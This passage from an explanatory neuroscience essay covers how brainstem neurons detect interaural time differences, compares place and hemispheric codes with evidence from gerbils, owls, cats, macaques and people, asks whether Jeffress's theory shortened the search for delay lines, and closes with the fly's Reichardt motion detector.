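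Evidence from young gerbils more directly supports a difference between the two paths. Martijn Sierksma and Gerard Borst found that soon after hearing begins, signals from the opposite ear take clearly longer to reach the MSO than those from the same-side ear. Best ITDs at that age favour the opposite ear even more than in adults. Over the next few weeks, both the travel times and the difference between them shrink.

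Sierksma and Borst (2024), in *Developmental fine-tuning of medial superior olive neurons*, also modelled how experience might reduce the bias. Their model cell started with equally strong inputs that had a range of travel times. A learning rule then changed the strength of each synapse according to whether it was active before or after the cell fired. Repeated exposure to sounds partly compensated for the longer path from the opposite ear. A cell's delay could therefore depend on which axons keep strong synapses as well as on how long the axons are. If so, anatomists could not determine the delay by measuring axon branches alone.

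### Dendrites of unequal length

The inputs from the two ears arrive on separate dendrites and travel along them to the cell body. They travel slowly because voltage in a dendrite spreads passively instead of being regenerated along the way, as a spike is. In the gerbil's MSO the average speed is about 0.3 metres per second, so an extra 39 micrometres of dendrite adds 130 microseconds, the same delay as nearly a millimetre of axon.

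Golding's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin investigated what creates the delay in mammals in *Dendritic delay lines shape the computation of sound location in neurons* (2026), which eLife published as a preprint with public reviews. The reviewing editor was Catherine Carr, who had traced the owl's delay lines with Konishi. The first reviewer wrote that the apparent lack of graded axonal delays had left the field with "little mechanistic handle" on how the MSO computes ITDs.

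The team worked with slices from gerbils 17 to 40 days old. Using a microscope that reveals fluorescent dye deep in the tissue, they placed one pipette on a cell body and another on a thin branch of one of its dendrites. They injected a current like that of a synapse into the branch and timed the resulting voltage at the cell body. The distance between the two pipettes predicted the delay poorly. For example, the voltage peaked noticeably later in a cell recorded 78 micrometres from the cell body than in another recorded at 73 micrometres.

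Recordings from single branches cannot show how a whole cell combines its inputs, so the team also built computer models of 40 cells with complete dendrites, chosen from 270 they had stained earlier. In most, the dendrites on one side were longer, thinner or more branched than those on the other. The team simulated inputs from both ears to 39 of the cells and varied the ITD. A cell responded best when the input from the ear feeding its slower dendrites came first. The best ITDs ranged from about −110 to +80 µs, nearly the whole range a gerbil naturally experiences.

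These delays hardly changed when the simulated inputs became stronger or weaker, which would help an animal judge direction equally well for loud and quiet sounds. But they depended on the team's assumption that each incoming axon runs along a dendrite from the dendrite's tip towards the cell body, activating synapses on the way at 1 metre per second. At other speeds, the range of best ITDs was different.

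Pecka's group had written in 2008 that most MSO cells "are not asymmetric", but they were arguing against Zhou's model, where the asymmetry lies in the starting point of the axon. According to the 2026 paper, the axon starts from a dendrite in only about a quarter of gerbil MSO cells. The dendrites in the new sample were also close to symmetrical on average, with only a slight tendency for the side fed by the same-side ear to be larger. Some cells were lopsided one way and some the other, so averaging hid the differences. MSO cells can therefore show no systematic asymmetry as a group while asymmetry within each cell is still a source of delay.

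The same symmetry limits what dendrites can explain. The median best ITD in the models was −20 µs, close to zero, but in living gerbils all 22 of Brand's ITD-sensitive cells fired most when the sound reached the opposite ear first, with peaks at or beyond the edge of the natural range. The shape of the dendrites also had no obvious relation to a cell's preferred frequency, so it cannot account for the longer best ITDs at low frequencies. Unequal dendrites better explain why cells tuned to the same frequency differ.

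Larger animals would need larger differences in dendrite length. For signals travelling at 0.3 metres per second, a delay of 650 µs, roughly the human maximum, requires an extra 195 micrometres of dendrite. According to the 2026 paper, MSO dendrites are longer in larger species and appear lopsided in several of those species, including people, but nobody has measured enough dendrites to say whether the difference is sufficient.

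The team also added inhibition to the models. Stronger inhibition narrowed the ITD curves and moved their steepest part closer to zero, but barely moved their centres. This conflicts with Myoga's results less than it seems to, because the simulated inhibition from each ear arrived 0.5 milliseconds before that ear's excitation. Myoga's group had found that similar inhibition on the two sides has nearly equal and opposite effects, and that the largest shifts in the slices required different timings for the two ears.

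### Which sources can coexist

Delays in the cochlea, the axons and the dendrites arise one after another, so a single cell could have all three, and they would roughly add up. Inhibition and the cell's potassium channels could then adjust the result. In an invented example, a cell with a best ITD of 250 µs might get 150 µs from a longer path from the opposite ear, 60 µs from inhibition and 40 µs from its dendrites. Blocking glycine would reduce its best ITD to 190 µs.

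The strychnine results are hard to reconcile with this account. The best phase in Brand's five cells fell almost to zero, which leaves little delay that could come from any other source. Yet signals from the opposite ear do take longer to arrive, at least in young gerbils, and this should leave a delay even without inhibition. Either something cancels that delay in adults, or the strychnine did more than block glycine. Side effects of the drug are an obvious possibility to test, because Brand's and Pecka's results contradict Franken's. One way is to apply strychnine to the same cell by both methods while recording its voltage, which would reveal any change in its resistance.

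The mechanisms also differ in what an experimenter should see in a single cell.

| Source of delay | Present in the response to one ear alone? | Best ITD after blocking glycine | Best ITD should vary with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axons | Yes | Unchanged | Travel time from each ear |
| Timed inhibition | Yes | Shifts | Arrival time of inhibition from each ear |
| Cochlear mismatch | Yes | Unchanged | Difference in tuning between the ears |
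| Unequal dendrites | Yes | Unchanged | Difference in delay between the two dendrites |
| Recent voltage | Not fully | Largely unchanged | Small voltages that precede the large ones |

To separate them, a physiologist would record the voltage in an MSO cell of a living adult gerbil, first with sound in each ear alone and then in both, and repeat the measurements with glycine blocked. The physiologist would then stain the cell, use a model of its dendrites to predict its best ITD, and compare the prediction with the measured value. Most of these steps are already possible, since Franken's group obtained voltage recordings and drawings of stained cells. The arrival time of the inhibition is the hardest to measure. Myoga's group wrote in 2014 that the methods available for living animals could not separate the inhibition from the excitation, and the case for timed inhibition depends on differences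 of a few tenths of a millisecond between their arrival times.

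## How the brain reads the timing signal, and tests in people, 2001 to 2026

Later parts of the brain have to turn the firing of MSO cells into a direction. This problem is largely separate from how the delays arise, because later cells receive only the MSO cells' spikes, whether the delay comes from an axon, a dendrite or inhibition. Researchers can therefore take the recorded best ITDs as given and ask which way of combining the responses locates a sound as well as a real animal does.

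### Slopes and peaks

The hemispheric code, a successor to Békésy's 1930 proposal, became the main rival to Jeffress's place code after McAlpine's team published their guinea pig recordings in 2001. It uses only the total activity on each side of the brain, regardless of which cells are firing.

The case for it is that a small movement of the sound changes a cell's firing much more on the slope of its tuning curve than near the flat peak, as in the guinea pig example.

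Random variation in firing matters too. If a cell fires r spikes on average, and the count varies from one presentation to the next as chance events do (a Poisson distribution), the information in one count is

information = (change in r per microsecond)² / r

Statisticians call this the Fisher information. The smallest change in ITD that an ideal observer can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of this information. The information is zero at the peak, however fast the cell fires. For the ideal detector, it is greatest slightly more than a quarter of a cycle from the peak. Many real tuning curves are sharper than a cosine, which brings the most informative point closer to the peak.

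Carr and MacLeod conclude that an array like Jeffress's, which relies on peaks, is efficient only for cells tuned to higher frequencies in animals with large ITD ranges.

### Where two channels become ambiguous

Suppose one group of cells prefers an ITD of an eighth of a cycle with the right ear leading, and the other prefers the same ITD with the left ear leading. Subtracting the second group's output from the first gives

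difference = 0.71 × sin(2πf × ITD)

| ITD (µs, right ear leading) | Difference at 500 Hz | Difference at 1000 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 150 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 250 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 350 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 650 | 0.63 | −0.57 |

For a gerbil, whose largest ITD is about 130 µs, the difference grows steadily from the midline to the side at both frequencies, so each value fits only one ITD. For a person, the difference rises and then falls, so one value can fit two ITDs. At 500 Hz, ITDs of 350 and 650 µs both give 0.63. These ITDs correspond to sources about 27 and 58 degrees to the side, by the low-frequency formula for a sphere. At 1000 Hz, an ITD of 500 µs gives the same difference as a source straight ahead.

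The difference between the two channels stops growing when the ITD reaches a quarter of a cycle. Two channels can therefore cover an animal's whole range of ITDs only at frequencies below 1 / (4 × largest ITD), which is about 1900 Hz for a gerbil but only 385 Hz for a person. Dividing the difference by the total activity moves that point to about 0.31 of a cycle and raises the human limit to about 470 Hz. People can detect ITDs in tones up to about 1400 Hz.

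Part of the ambiguity comes from the sound itself, because a steady 1000 Hz tone produces the same signals at the ears for ITDs of 650 and −350 µs. But the confusion between 350 and 650 µs at 500 Hz comes from the code. A sound containing both frequencies would resolve it, since the 1000 Hz readings for those two ITDs have opposite signs. To use that difference in sign, the brain would have to keep a separate reading for each frequency band.

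*Location Coding by Opponent Neural Populations in the Auditory Cortex* (Stecker, Harrington and Middlebrooks, 2005) reported that most neurons recorded in cats responded best to sounds far to one side, but their firing changed most when the source was near the midline. Here too, estimates of location based on these responses separated left from right sharply but were much worse at distinguishing positions on the same side. The team proposed that the cortex compares opposing populations of neurons.

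### The most accurate arrangement

In *Optimal neural population coding of an auditory spatial cue* (2004), Nicol Harper and McAlpine offered a way to reconcile the findings in owls and small mammals. They assumed that evolution favours the set of best ITDs that lets a population of noisy neurons represent natural ITDs most accurately. For a given head size and tone frequency, they varied the best ITDs of model neurons to minimise the error across the animal's range of ITDs.

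The best arrangement of tuning curves depends on how far the head can shift a tone between the ears, measured in cycles. This maximum shift is the largest interaural time difference (ITD) multiplied by the tone's frequency. A gerbil's largest ITD is 120 µs, so its head can shift a 500 Hz tone by only 0.06 of a cycle to either side. All natural ITDs then fall on a short stretch of each tuning curve, and the best arrangement puts a steep part of the curve there. In this arrangement, the cells form two groups with best ITDs outside the natural range.

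When the delay between the ears can reach half a cycle of a tone in either direction, every possible phase difference occurs in nature. The best arrangement is then to spread the cells evenly across the cycle, much as in Jeffress's model. For people, Harper and McAlpine calculated that two groups of cells are best below 400 Hz and an even spread is best above it.

Fischer and Seidl point out that a set of cells can maximize the Fisher information at some frequency and still be too inaccurate to distinguish natural ITDs. An optimal arrangement of best ITDs also does not determine how the brain reads the cells' responses. Cells with evenly spread best ITDs could support a place code, but a later stage could equally well use the slopes of their tuning curves.

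### A test in five species

Ten years later, Harper, Scott and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency and Head Size*, compared the theory, which by then made more detailed predictions, with recordings from five mammals. Below a threshold frequency, at which the head can delay a tone between the ears by about 0.12 of a cycle, most best ITDs should lie outside the natural range. Just above the threshold, best ITDs should cluster around zero. At still higher frequencies, they should form two clusters inside the range, and finally spread evenly.

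| Species | Largest ITD (µs) | Threshold (Hz) | Best ITDs outside the range, below the threshold | Where recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo rat | 105 | 1143 | 48 of 56 (86%) | Superior olivary complex |
| Gerbil | 120 | 1000 | 28 of 34 (82%) | MSO |
| Guinea pig | 245–330 | 369 | 69 of 94 (73%) | Midbrain |
| Cat | 250–325 | 387 | 29 of 40 (73%) | Midbrain |
| Macaque | 470–575 | 209 | 51 of 78 (65%) | Cortex |

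A newer figure for the guinea pig's range of interaural time differences (ITDs) is about twice the 150 µs assumed in 2001. With this wider range, the one-eighth rule puts best ITDs within the range at frequencies above about 420 Hz, instead of 830 Hz. Many cells that had seemed to prefer delays outside the animal's range therefore prefer delays within it.

In every species, significantly more than half of the low-frequency cells had best ITDs outside the natural range. This is good evidence against a place code confined to natural ITDs, but weaker evidence for two distinct groups, because evenly spread best ITDs would also fall mostly outside the range. Below the threshold frequency, the natural range covers less than 24 per cent of a cycle, so an even spread over the whole cycle would put more than 76 per cent of best ITDs outside it. The proportions in the guinea pig, cat and macaque were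 all lower than that. In the two smallest species, however, the distributions had two clear peaks.

The middle frequencies offer a more distinctive test, because neither Jeffress's model nor the hemispheric code predicts a central cluster that gives way to two clusters inside the range. Harper and colleagues looked for a shortage of best ITDs close to zero as a sign of two clusters. They found this shortage in guinea pigs from 500 to 1000 Hz, in cats from 1000 to 1250 Hz and in macaques from 600 to 800 Hz. They found no significant shortage at the lower frequencies where they expected a central cluster. Some of these tests used few cells (14 in the cat's band) and passed narrowly. A central cluster that the theory predicted for macaques at 800 to 1000 Hz was missing.

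Only the macaque data extended to high enough frequencies to test whether best ITDs were evenly spread. They were unevenly distributed at every frequency below 1000 Hz, but above 1000 Hz the team could not distinguish their distribution from an even one. The 1280 values came from 248 neurons, each tested with several tones, so they were not independent.

The theory correctly predicts the broad trend and explains, without appealing to ancestry, why gerbils and owls might have different arrangements. Its finer predictions rest on less evidence. Cats and guinea pigs have similar ranges, but their arrangements change at different frequencies. Harper's team suggested afterwards that cats, as predators, may devote more cells to the region in front of them.

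### Decoders that use the differences between cells

In the hemispheric code, variation among the cells on one side is irrelevant. In *Decoding neural responses to temporal cues for sound localization*, Goodman, Benichoux and Brette (2013) argued that this variation allows an animal to recognize a direction when the sound changes. They simulated up to 480 cells, with best ITDs drawn from recordings in guinea pigs and cats, and played each cell 11 hours of sound. Recording that much from real cells, one at a time, would take more than seven months.

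They compared several ways of estimating the ITD from the simulated spikes. A peak decoder takes the best ITD of the most active cell as its estimate. This is the most literal reading of Jeffress, and it did badly because one cell's spike count is very noisy. Averaging over cells with similar best ITDs helped. A hemispheric decoder subtracts the total spike count on one side from the total on the other and divides by their sum. A pattern decoder stores the average response of every cell to each ITD, then finds the stored pattern most like the new response.

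In the two-channel example, the difference between the two groups' outputs is the same for the 500 Hz tone at ITDs of 350 and 650 µs. A pattern decoder could tell these ITDs apart with a third group of cells whose best ITD is zero, because that group's output is 1.23 at 350 µs and 0.77 at 650 µs. The simulated guinea pig cells produced a similar ambiguity near 1300 Hz, where a hemispheric reading of −0.8 fitted ITDs of both 100 and 300 µs.

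When Goodman and colleagues calibrated and tested the decoders on noise in the same narrow frequency band, the hemispheric decoder did well for guinea pigs and poorly for cats, except at very low frequencies. They then calibrated the decoders on noise covering all frequencies and tested them on other sounds. If a sound had more low frequencies than the calibration noise, the hemispheric decoder placed it too close to the midline, because the difference between the two sides changes less steeply with ITD at low frequencies. The pattern decoder tolerated a wider range of changes.

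They also simulated sounds as they reach the ears of real or stuffed animals, and compared the hemispheric decoder's average error with behaviour.

| Animal | Error in behaviour | Error of the hemispheric decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2–4° near the midline | 5° |
| Human | About 5° in front | About 10° at best |
| Barn owl | Less than about 10° | More than 30° |

The simulations were easier than the behavioural tests because the sources stayed at ear height and there was no background noise. The pattern decoder's error for the cat was close to zero, lower than any real cat's. Goodman's team used the decoder to measure how much information the cells contain and did not propose that the brain works this way.

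The slope argument is about acuity, the ability to notice that a sound has moved. An owl striking at a mouse needs accuracy, the ability to tell where a sound is, even if it has never heard that exact sound before. A code can provide very good acuity but poor accuracy.

Brain damage provides separate evidence. Cats and people who have lost the inferior colliculus on one side locate sounds poorly on the opposite side but almost normally on the same side. A code that compares the two hemispheres should fail for sounds on both sides. When Goodman's team deleted all the simulated cells on one side and recalibrated the pattern decoder, the decoder also lost accuracy mainly for sounds on one side. The patients and cats could also use other cues, such as level differences, so these cases do not isolate the effect of the ITD.

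The comparison between decoders was not quite even. In the later tests, the pattern decoder made an estimate in each frequency band and then combined the estimates, while the hemispheric decoder pooled the bands after a correction for frequency. The hemispheric decoder might have done better if it had also read its two channels separately in each band. The team also had to guess the distribution of best ITDs in people, although the hemispheric decoder did poorly with all three distributions they tried.

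Recordings from real neurons have since given a similar result. Wood, Town and Bizley (2019), in *Neurons in primary auditory cortex represent sound source location in a cue-invariant manner*, recorded neurons in ferrets while the animals judged the relative positions of sounds. Decoders that used the pattern of firing across neurons outperformed those with two channels.

### What trained networks add

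Researchers have also trained artificial networks to locate sounds, to test what information the task requires. Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, gave networks simulated spikes from 32,000 auditory nerve fibres per ear and trained them on natural sounds. They then lowered the frequency at which phase locking began to fail. The average error rose by 6.4 degrees as this cutoff fell from 3000 to 50 Hz, but almost all of the increase came below 1000 Hz. The pattern of errors was most human-like in networks with a cutoff of 1000 Hz.

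The result helps explain why people might ignore fine timing at higher frequencies even though the auditory nerve carries it. It is not evidence for one code over the other, because the networks could combine the spikes in ways that no brain uses.

A smaller project shows that a trained network can easily look like Jeffress's circuit. For *Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction via a Massively Collaborative Process* (2025), Ghosh, Habashy and colleagues trained networks of simulated spiking neurons to estimate the phase difference between two pure tones. Accuracy improved when the voltage in the neurons decayed faster, which at first suggested coincidence detection. Closer analysis showed that the networks were subtracting pairs of signals to find the delay at which they cancelled. The inputs already included a range of delays, so the networks did not have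 to create any. The team describe their scientific results as "not groundbreaking", but the results show that a graded set of delays can be useful without coincidence detectors.

### Do soft sounds move towards the midline?

Physiologists cannot routinely record from single cells in the human brainstem, so tests in people need a perception or brain signal that the two codes predict differently. Ihlefeld, Alamatsaz and Shapley (2019) tested the effect of loudness on perceived location in *Population rate-coding predicts correctly that human sound localization depends on sound intensity*. In a place code, a soft sound makes the cells fire less, but the peak of activity stays in the same position. If the brain instead subtracts one side's activity from the other's, lower firing also shrinks the difference, so a soft sound should seem closer to the midline. For example, if the two sides fire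 60 and 40 spikes for a loud sound and 30 and 20 for a soft one, the difference falls from 20 to 10.

Ten listeners heard one-second bursts of noise, from 300 to 1200 Hz, through earphones. Each burst had one of 11 ITDs from −375 to 375 µs and was 5 to 25 decibels above the listener's threshold. Over 1100 trials, each listener marked on a touchscreen how far to the side the bursts seemed to be. Softer sounds did seem nearer the midline. The result held in a second experiment, where the team adjusted the noise so that all its frequencies were about equally audible.

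eLife, the journal that published the study, announced in *How do we localize sounds?* that it "resolves a longstanding controversy". Ihlefeld and colleagues were more careful. They called the shift small and noted that a brain that divides one side's activity by the other's may not produce it. In the example, the ratio is 1.5 for both sounds.

Fischer and Peña's model of the owl offers another explanation that keeps the map. The model combines a noisy ITD with an expectation that sounds come from the front, so the estimate moves closer to the midline as the noise increases. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, a source at 30 degrees seems to be at 26. If a softer sound raises the noise in the evidence from 10 to 15 degrees, the estimate falls to 22. Ihlefeld's simulated place code did become more variable for soft sounds, but the team read direction from its peak, without any such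 expectation. The experiment is therefore evidence only against reading a map in that simple way.

Other data from human listeners are compatible with a place code. *Natural ITD statistics predict human auditory spatial perception* compared people's ability to detect changes in ITD with a classic model in which more cells respond best to ITDs near the midline. Minor changes to the density of the model's cells were enough to match how reliable each ITD is in natural listening.

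### Recordings from the human cortex

Researchers can measure the combined activity of many cortical neurons from outside the head by recording magnetic fields (magnetoencephalography, or MEG) or voltages (electroencephalography, or EEG). Some experiments use adaptation to distinguish neighboring groups of neurons. One sound weakens the response to the next, and the effect is stronger if both sounds activate the same neurons.

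Salminen, May and colleagues (2009) used this method in *A Population Rate Code of Auditory Space in the Human Cortex*. They found that two sounds on the same side of the head activated the same population of neurons however far apart the sounds were, as the hemispheric code predicts.

*A common periodic representation of interaural time differences in mammalian cortex* (Salminen, Jones and colleagues, 2018) later tested whether the cortex groups sounds by direction or by phase. It measured the response to noise centred on 500 Hz that led by 500 µs at the left ear, played after noise that led by 500 or 1500 µs at either ear. People hear all of these sounds on the side that leads. Noise leading by 500 µs at the right ear weakened the response least, because it was exactly half a cycle away from the test sound. If the cortex grouped sounds by direction, noise leading by 1500 µs at the right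 ear should have weakened it least. Guinea pigs gave much the same pattern, although all four time differences exceed what their heads can produce.

Phase therefore matters in the human cortex as it does in small mammals. But any coincidence detector, including those in Jeffress's model, responds again after a full cycle. The 2018 team tried two distributions of best ITDs, one limited to half a cycle and one extending much further. Both fitted the data about equally well.

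In *The neural representation of an auditory spatial cue in the primate cortex*, Undurraga, Luke and colleagues (2024) examined how far the best ITDs extend. Many models of human hearing assume that some cells are tuned to delays of several cycles. If so, a longer ITD should activate different cells. If best ITDs instead stay within a narrow range, the same cells should move in and out of step as the ITD grows, so their total activity should rise and fall.

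MEG and EEG showed this rise and fall in auditory cortex and beyond it. Listeners' ratings of how focused or diffuse the sounds seemed followed the same pattern. Model neurons with best ITDs in a narrow range that depended on frequency reproduced the pattern accurately. After the team allowed for head size, the inferred distribution of best ITDs closely resembled the one recorded from macaque cortex.

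Macquarie University, where the team worked, made a much larger claim in *How brain research breakthrough could spark next generation of hearing devices* (Gowing, 2024), which said the research had "busted a 75 year-old theory". The article quotes McAlpine, the senior author, as saying that gerbils, guinea pigs, rhesus monkeys and people are alike in this respect. It also says McAlpine had shown that the old model fails even in the barn owl, although a review McAlpine wrote with Grothe accepts the owl's axonal delay lines.

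The measurements count only against models that give people dedicated cells for very long delays. Jeffress's place code for natural directions does not need such cells. MEG and EEG also cannot show whether delay lines feed the human MSO, or which cells a later stage uses to judge direction.

The cortex may not preserve the brainstem's code. Belliveau, Lyamzin and Lesica found in *The Neural Representation of Interaural Time Differences in Gerbils* that the code changes between the brainstem and the cortex. Salminen and colleagues describe similar evidence from brain imaging in people. Noise with an interaural time difference of 1500 µs activated one side of the midbrain more than the other, but both sides of the cortex equally.

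The comparison with macaques also doesn't fit the headline well. Undurraga and colleagues conclude that the human arrangement suits head size and frequency "in an optimal manner". According to the optimal-coding theory, a gerbil should have two groups of cells at all but the highest frequencies, while a large primate should have an even spread, like the one in Jeffress's model, at its higher frequencies. The macaque recordings were consistent with such a spread above 1000 Hz. If people resemble macaques, part of the human range may look more like Jeffress's model than anything in a gerbil does.

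Even after the university's announcement, Ghosh and colleagues, including Dan Goodman of the 2013 decoder study, still described Jeffress's model as "widely accepted" in July 2025. They presented the hemispheric code as a response to the Jeffress model's sensitivity to neural noise, and the pattern decoder as a response to the failures of both models.

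## Whether having the theory first shortened the search

Jeffress's model was right about the owl's delay lines and at best partly right about mammals, but neither result shows whether it saved anyone time. The model shortened the search only if researchers would have found the owl's circuit later without it. Carr and Konishi first reported the delay lines in 1988, but nobody knows when someone would have found them if Jeffress had never proposed his model.

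Forty years passed between Jeffress's paper and the first report on the owl's axons. The theory could have saved twenty years or none, and the interval alone can't show which, because we don't know when the discovery would have happened without the theory.

| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffress's paper, 1948 | Delay lines in the owl, 1988 and 1990 | 40 and 42 |
| Map of space in the owl's midbrain, 1978 | Delay lines in the owl, 1988 and 1990 | 10 and 12 |
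| Guinea pig recordings that challenged the model, 2001 | Source of the delay in mammals, unsettled in 2026 | 25 so far |

The theory hardly seems to have helped if the search is counted from 1948, when Jeffress published it. The work looks quick if counted from 1978, given that the group had to trace a pathway back through several relays and then measure delays in single axons. It took only seven years if counted from 1981, when Moiseff and Konishi reported midbrain neurons tuned to ITDs.

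The end date is just as flexible. In 1975, Parks and Rubel suggested that certain axons in the chicken form a delay line. If that counts as the discovery, the wait after Jeffress's paper falls to 27 years.

The mammalian figure depends on the starting date. It counts from 2001, when the guinea pig recordings cast doubt on an old answer, but physiologists had been recording from ITD-sensitive neurons in cats since 1966. Counting from then, the figure would be 60 years. Physiologists studying mammals also face a harder task than the owl group did, because the effects are smaller and the cells are harder to record from. The contrast between owls and mammals is therefore poor evidence that a correct theory speeds up research and a wrong one slows it down.

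### The years in which the theory could have helped

A fairer starting point is the year when someone could first have done the decisive experiment. Carr and Konishi's version depended on staining single axons, which became practical in 1976, so for the first 28 of the 40 years no theory, however good, could have led to their result in that form. For the next five years, the owl group had not yet reported neurons tuned to ITDs, so it had little for Jeffress's model to explain.

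In the seven years that remain, the model probably did save time, because it gave the group a reason to make measurements that would otherwise have seemed pointless. Spikes in the owl's axons took up to 160 µs to cross the nucleus, which is 0.8 of a cycle at 5 kHz. A physiologist with no theory in mind would have seen axons firing at many different phases, and might well have attributed this to variation between cells. Sullivan and Konishi had a reason to plot phase against depth when they tracked the field potential through the nucleus in 1986.

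The group also knew from the model which results would count against it, such as delays that were the same at every depth, so they could learn a lot from one set of recordings.

Choosing to study the owl was probably the most important decision, but researchers made it because they were interested in hunting behaviour, not because of the theory. The owl's reliance on high frequencies turned out to make the delays easier to detect, and no reader of Jeffress's paper could have picked the species for that reason in 1948.

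Work on the chicken gives some indication of what would have happened without the owl group. Rubel's laboratory found the delay lines through anatomy, and its drawings of the branching axons readily suggest a role in timing. This shows that the evidence could have come from another animal. But Parks and Rubel already had Jeffress's theory in mind in 1975, so their work can't show that someone else would have thought of it.

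Exner proposed a similar idea for vision in 1894, 54 years before Jeffress. *How Flies See Motion* (Borst and Groschner, 2023) describes his circuit, which was meant to explain how we see movement. Signals from neighbouring points in an image spread through the nervous system in opposite directions at a constant speed, and the place where they add up depends on which point the light reached first. Replacing the two points with two ears gives something close to Jeffress's row of cells.

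So the time saved depends on whether we imagine history without Jeffress's paper or without any theory of this kind. Without the paper, somebody who knew about Exner's circuit, or an engineer who knew about cross-correlation, might well have proposed delay lines by the time the owl group needed them, so the paper itself could have saved almost no time. Without any such theory, the final stage would surely have taken longer. If it would have taken twice as long, the theory saved seven years, but nobody can check that assumption. The theory could plausibly have saved several years but not several decades, because for most of the period the group lacked the methods or the neurons to trace.

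### The possible cost in mammals

A theory can also slow research if researchers keep fitting their results to it, and this seems to have happened in some of the work on mammals. Anatomists had found signs of inhibition in the cat's MSO by 1969, but Brand's group didn't publish the effect of blocking it in gerbils until 33 years later, perhaps because nobody working from Jeffress's model had a reason to try. Nine years also passed between the 1992 report of guinea pig neurons with best ITDs outside the animal's range and the argument that such neurons are evidence of a different code.

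The cat's axons are perhaps the clearest example, because Smith, Joris and Yin saw a delay line in them in 1993 but doubted it in 2011, after reconstructing the same axons with Karino.

None of this proves that the model caused the delay. Applying a drug to a single MSO cell without losing the recording is difficult. The 2011 computer reconstruction was also a better measurement than the one from 1993. And if Joris and Yin are right that the evidence from cats still largely supports Jeffress, their field lost less time than its critics think.

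Mammalian physiologists had an alternative to Jeffress's model in Békésy's theory, so from 1948 they could have designed experiments to distinguish the two. Instead, they mostly tested Jeffress's predictions one at a time. Using only one theory may have been a bigger problem than having a theory in advance.

Leibold and Grothe think that most of the model's predictions fail in mammals, but they still defend its usefulness. They argue that a model is especially useful when some of its predictions turn out to be wrong, and that the mismatches with Jeffress's model led to new hypotheses and findings well beyond this circuit.

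In one of their examples, on adaptation, a listener hears a long sound from one direction and then judges where a second sound comes from. If each direction has its own few cells, the first sound should tire only the cells for its direction and leave judgements of other directions unchanged. In experiments, the first sound instead shifts judgements across a whole side of space and beyond. Leibold and Grothe link this shift to a feedback loop in which MSO cells excite a neighbouring nucleus, which then reduces transmitter release onto the MSO.

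The adaptation result is weaker evidence against Jeffress than it seems. In the five-cell example at 500 Hz, the neighbours of the most active cell fired 90 per cent as much as it did, so a long sound would tire much of the row. But the broader defence is reasonable, because best ITDs outside the range the head can produce surprised only people who expected a place code, and that surprise led to two decades of experiments on inhibition and dendrites.

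This improves knowledge but does not obviously save time. A failed prediction adds candidate explanations before it rules any out. In mammals, the list of possible sources of delay has grown since 2001, and physiologists have not yet agreed on which matter most.

### A motion detector without neurons

Other theories have come before the discovery of their circuits, and one of the best known concerns how the brain detects the direction of motion. A single light-sensitive cell in the eye gives the same signal whether a bar passes it from left to right or from right to left, so the brain has to compare signals from neighbouring points to work out the direction. In 1956 Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed a model of this comparison, which they had deduced from the way a tethered beetle turned as it walked on a spherical maze. They described only operations on signals and did not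 mention neurons.

Let A and B be the signals from two neighbouring points. The detector delays the signal from A by a time D and multiplies it by the signal from B. A mirror-image unit delays B and multiplies it by A. The detector then subtracts the second product from the first:

output = average of A(t − D) × B(t) − average of A(t) × B(t − D)

Suppose a striped pattern makes the light at each point rise and fall smoothly f times a second, and takes a time T to travel from A to B. If each signal is 1 + cos(2πft), shifted by the travel time at B, the output is

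output = sin(2πfD) × sin(2πfT)

If the pattern moves the other way, T becomes negative and the output changes sign. For example, at two cycles a second with D at 50 milliseconds, the output is +0.35 when T is 50 milliseconds and −0.35 when T is −50 milliseconds.

With D set to an eighth of a cycle, this expression becomes the formula used earlier for the ears, where the difference between two auditory channels is 0.71 × sin(2πf × ITD). The original motion detector works on the same principle, but it uses a filter that smears and delays the signal instead of the fixed delay in this example.

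Oddly, the detector should respond less to very fast motion than to moderate motion. If the stripes speed up, f rises and T falls in proportion, so the second sine stays constant. The output then depends on sin(2πfD), which grows until D is a quarter of a cycle and then shrinks. Borst and Groschner report that the behaviour of flies, and recordings from the large neurons that collect motion signals, closely match this prediction and others.

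That agreement did not lead anyone to the cells. In *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, a talk at MIT, Alexander Borst (2024) recalls arriving in Reichardt's institute in 1984 and spending years testing the model against recordings. He calls what followed "a very long, very unsatisfying period", because the neurons that might carry out the steps were too small to record from. About a hundred types of these neurons lie behind each facet of the eye. Ramón y Cajal and a colleague had drawn the right ones, now called T4 and T5 cells, in 1915.

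Genetic tools available in fruit flies removed the obstacle. Borst switched from larger flies to the fruit fly about twenty years before the talk. Gerald Rubin and colleagues at the Janelia Research Campus supplied strains of fly in which researchers could switch on a gene in one chosen type of neuron. With such a strain, Borst's group made T4 and T5 cells produce a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active, and watched the cells through a microscope as stripes moved past the fly. In 2013 they reported that each cell responds to motion in one of four directions. T4 cells respond to moving light edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. When the group blocked both types, flies no longer turned to follow a rotating pattern.

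Other researchers used electron microscopy to map which neurons connect to T4 cells, and Borst's group published an explanation of the multiplication in 2022. One input, from a cell called Mi9, inhibits the T4 cell in the dark. An edge of light moving in the preferred direction reaches Mi9's part of the image first and silences Mi9. This closes channels in the T4 cell's membrane and raises its electrical resistance. Excitation from the next point then produces a larger voltage, because voltage is current times resistance. In an invented example, a current of 2 picoamperes produces 8 millivolts across 4 gigaohms and 12 millivolts across 6. When the group removed the receptor through which Mi9 acts, T4 cells responded strongly to motion in many directions.

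The fly's circuit differs from the 1956 model in several ways. It processes light and dark edges separately. It enhances responses to motion in one direction, as the model does, but also suppresses responses to motion in the opposite direction, as Barlow and Levick proposed for the rabbit's retina in 1965. Inhibitory cells also carry the result for one direction to neurons that prefer the opposite one, so the circuit does not repeat the whole calculation in mirror image.

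The model helped Borst's group recognize what they had found, because they knew to look for a fast input, a slow input and something that multiplied them. It helped less with the split into light and dark pathways, which physiologists already knew from the vertebrate retina. Borst says colleagues teased the group for taking so long to find the split.

### A ring model built for rats

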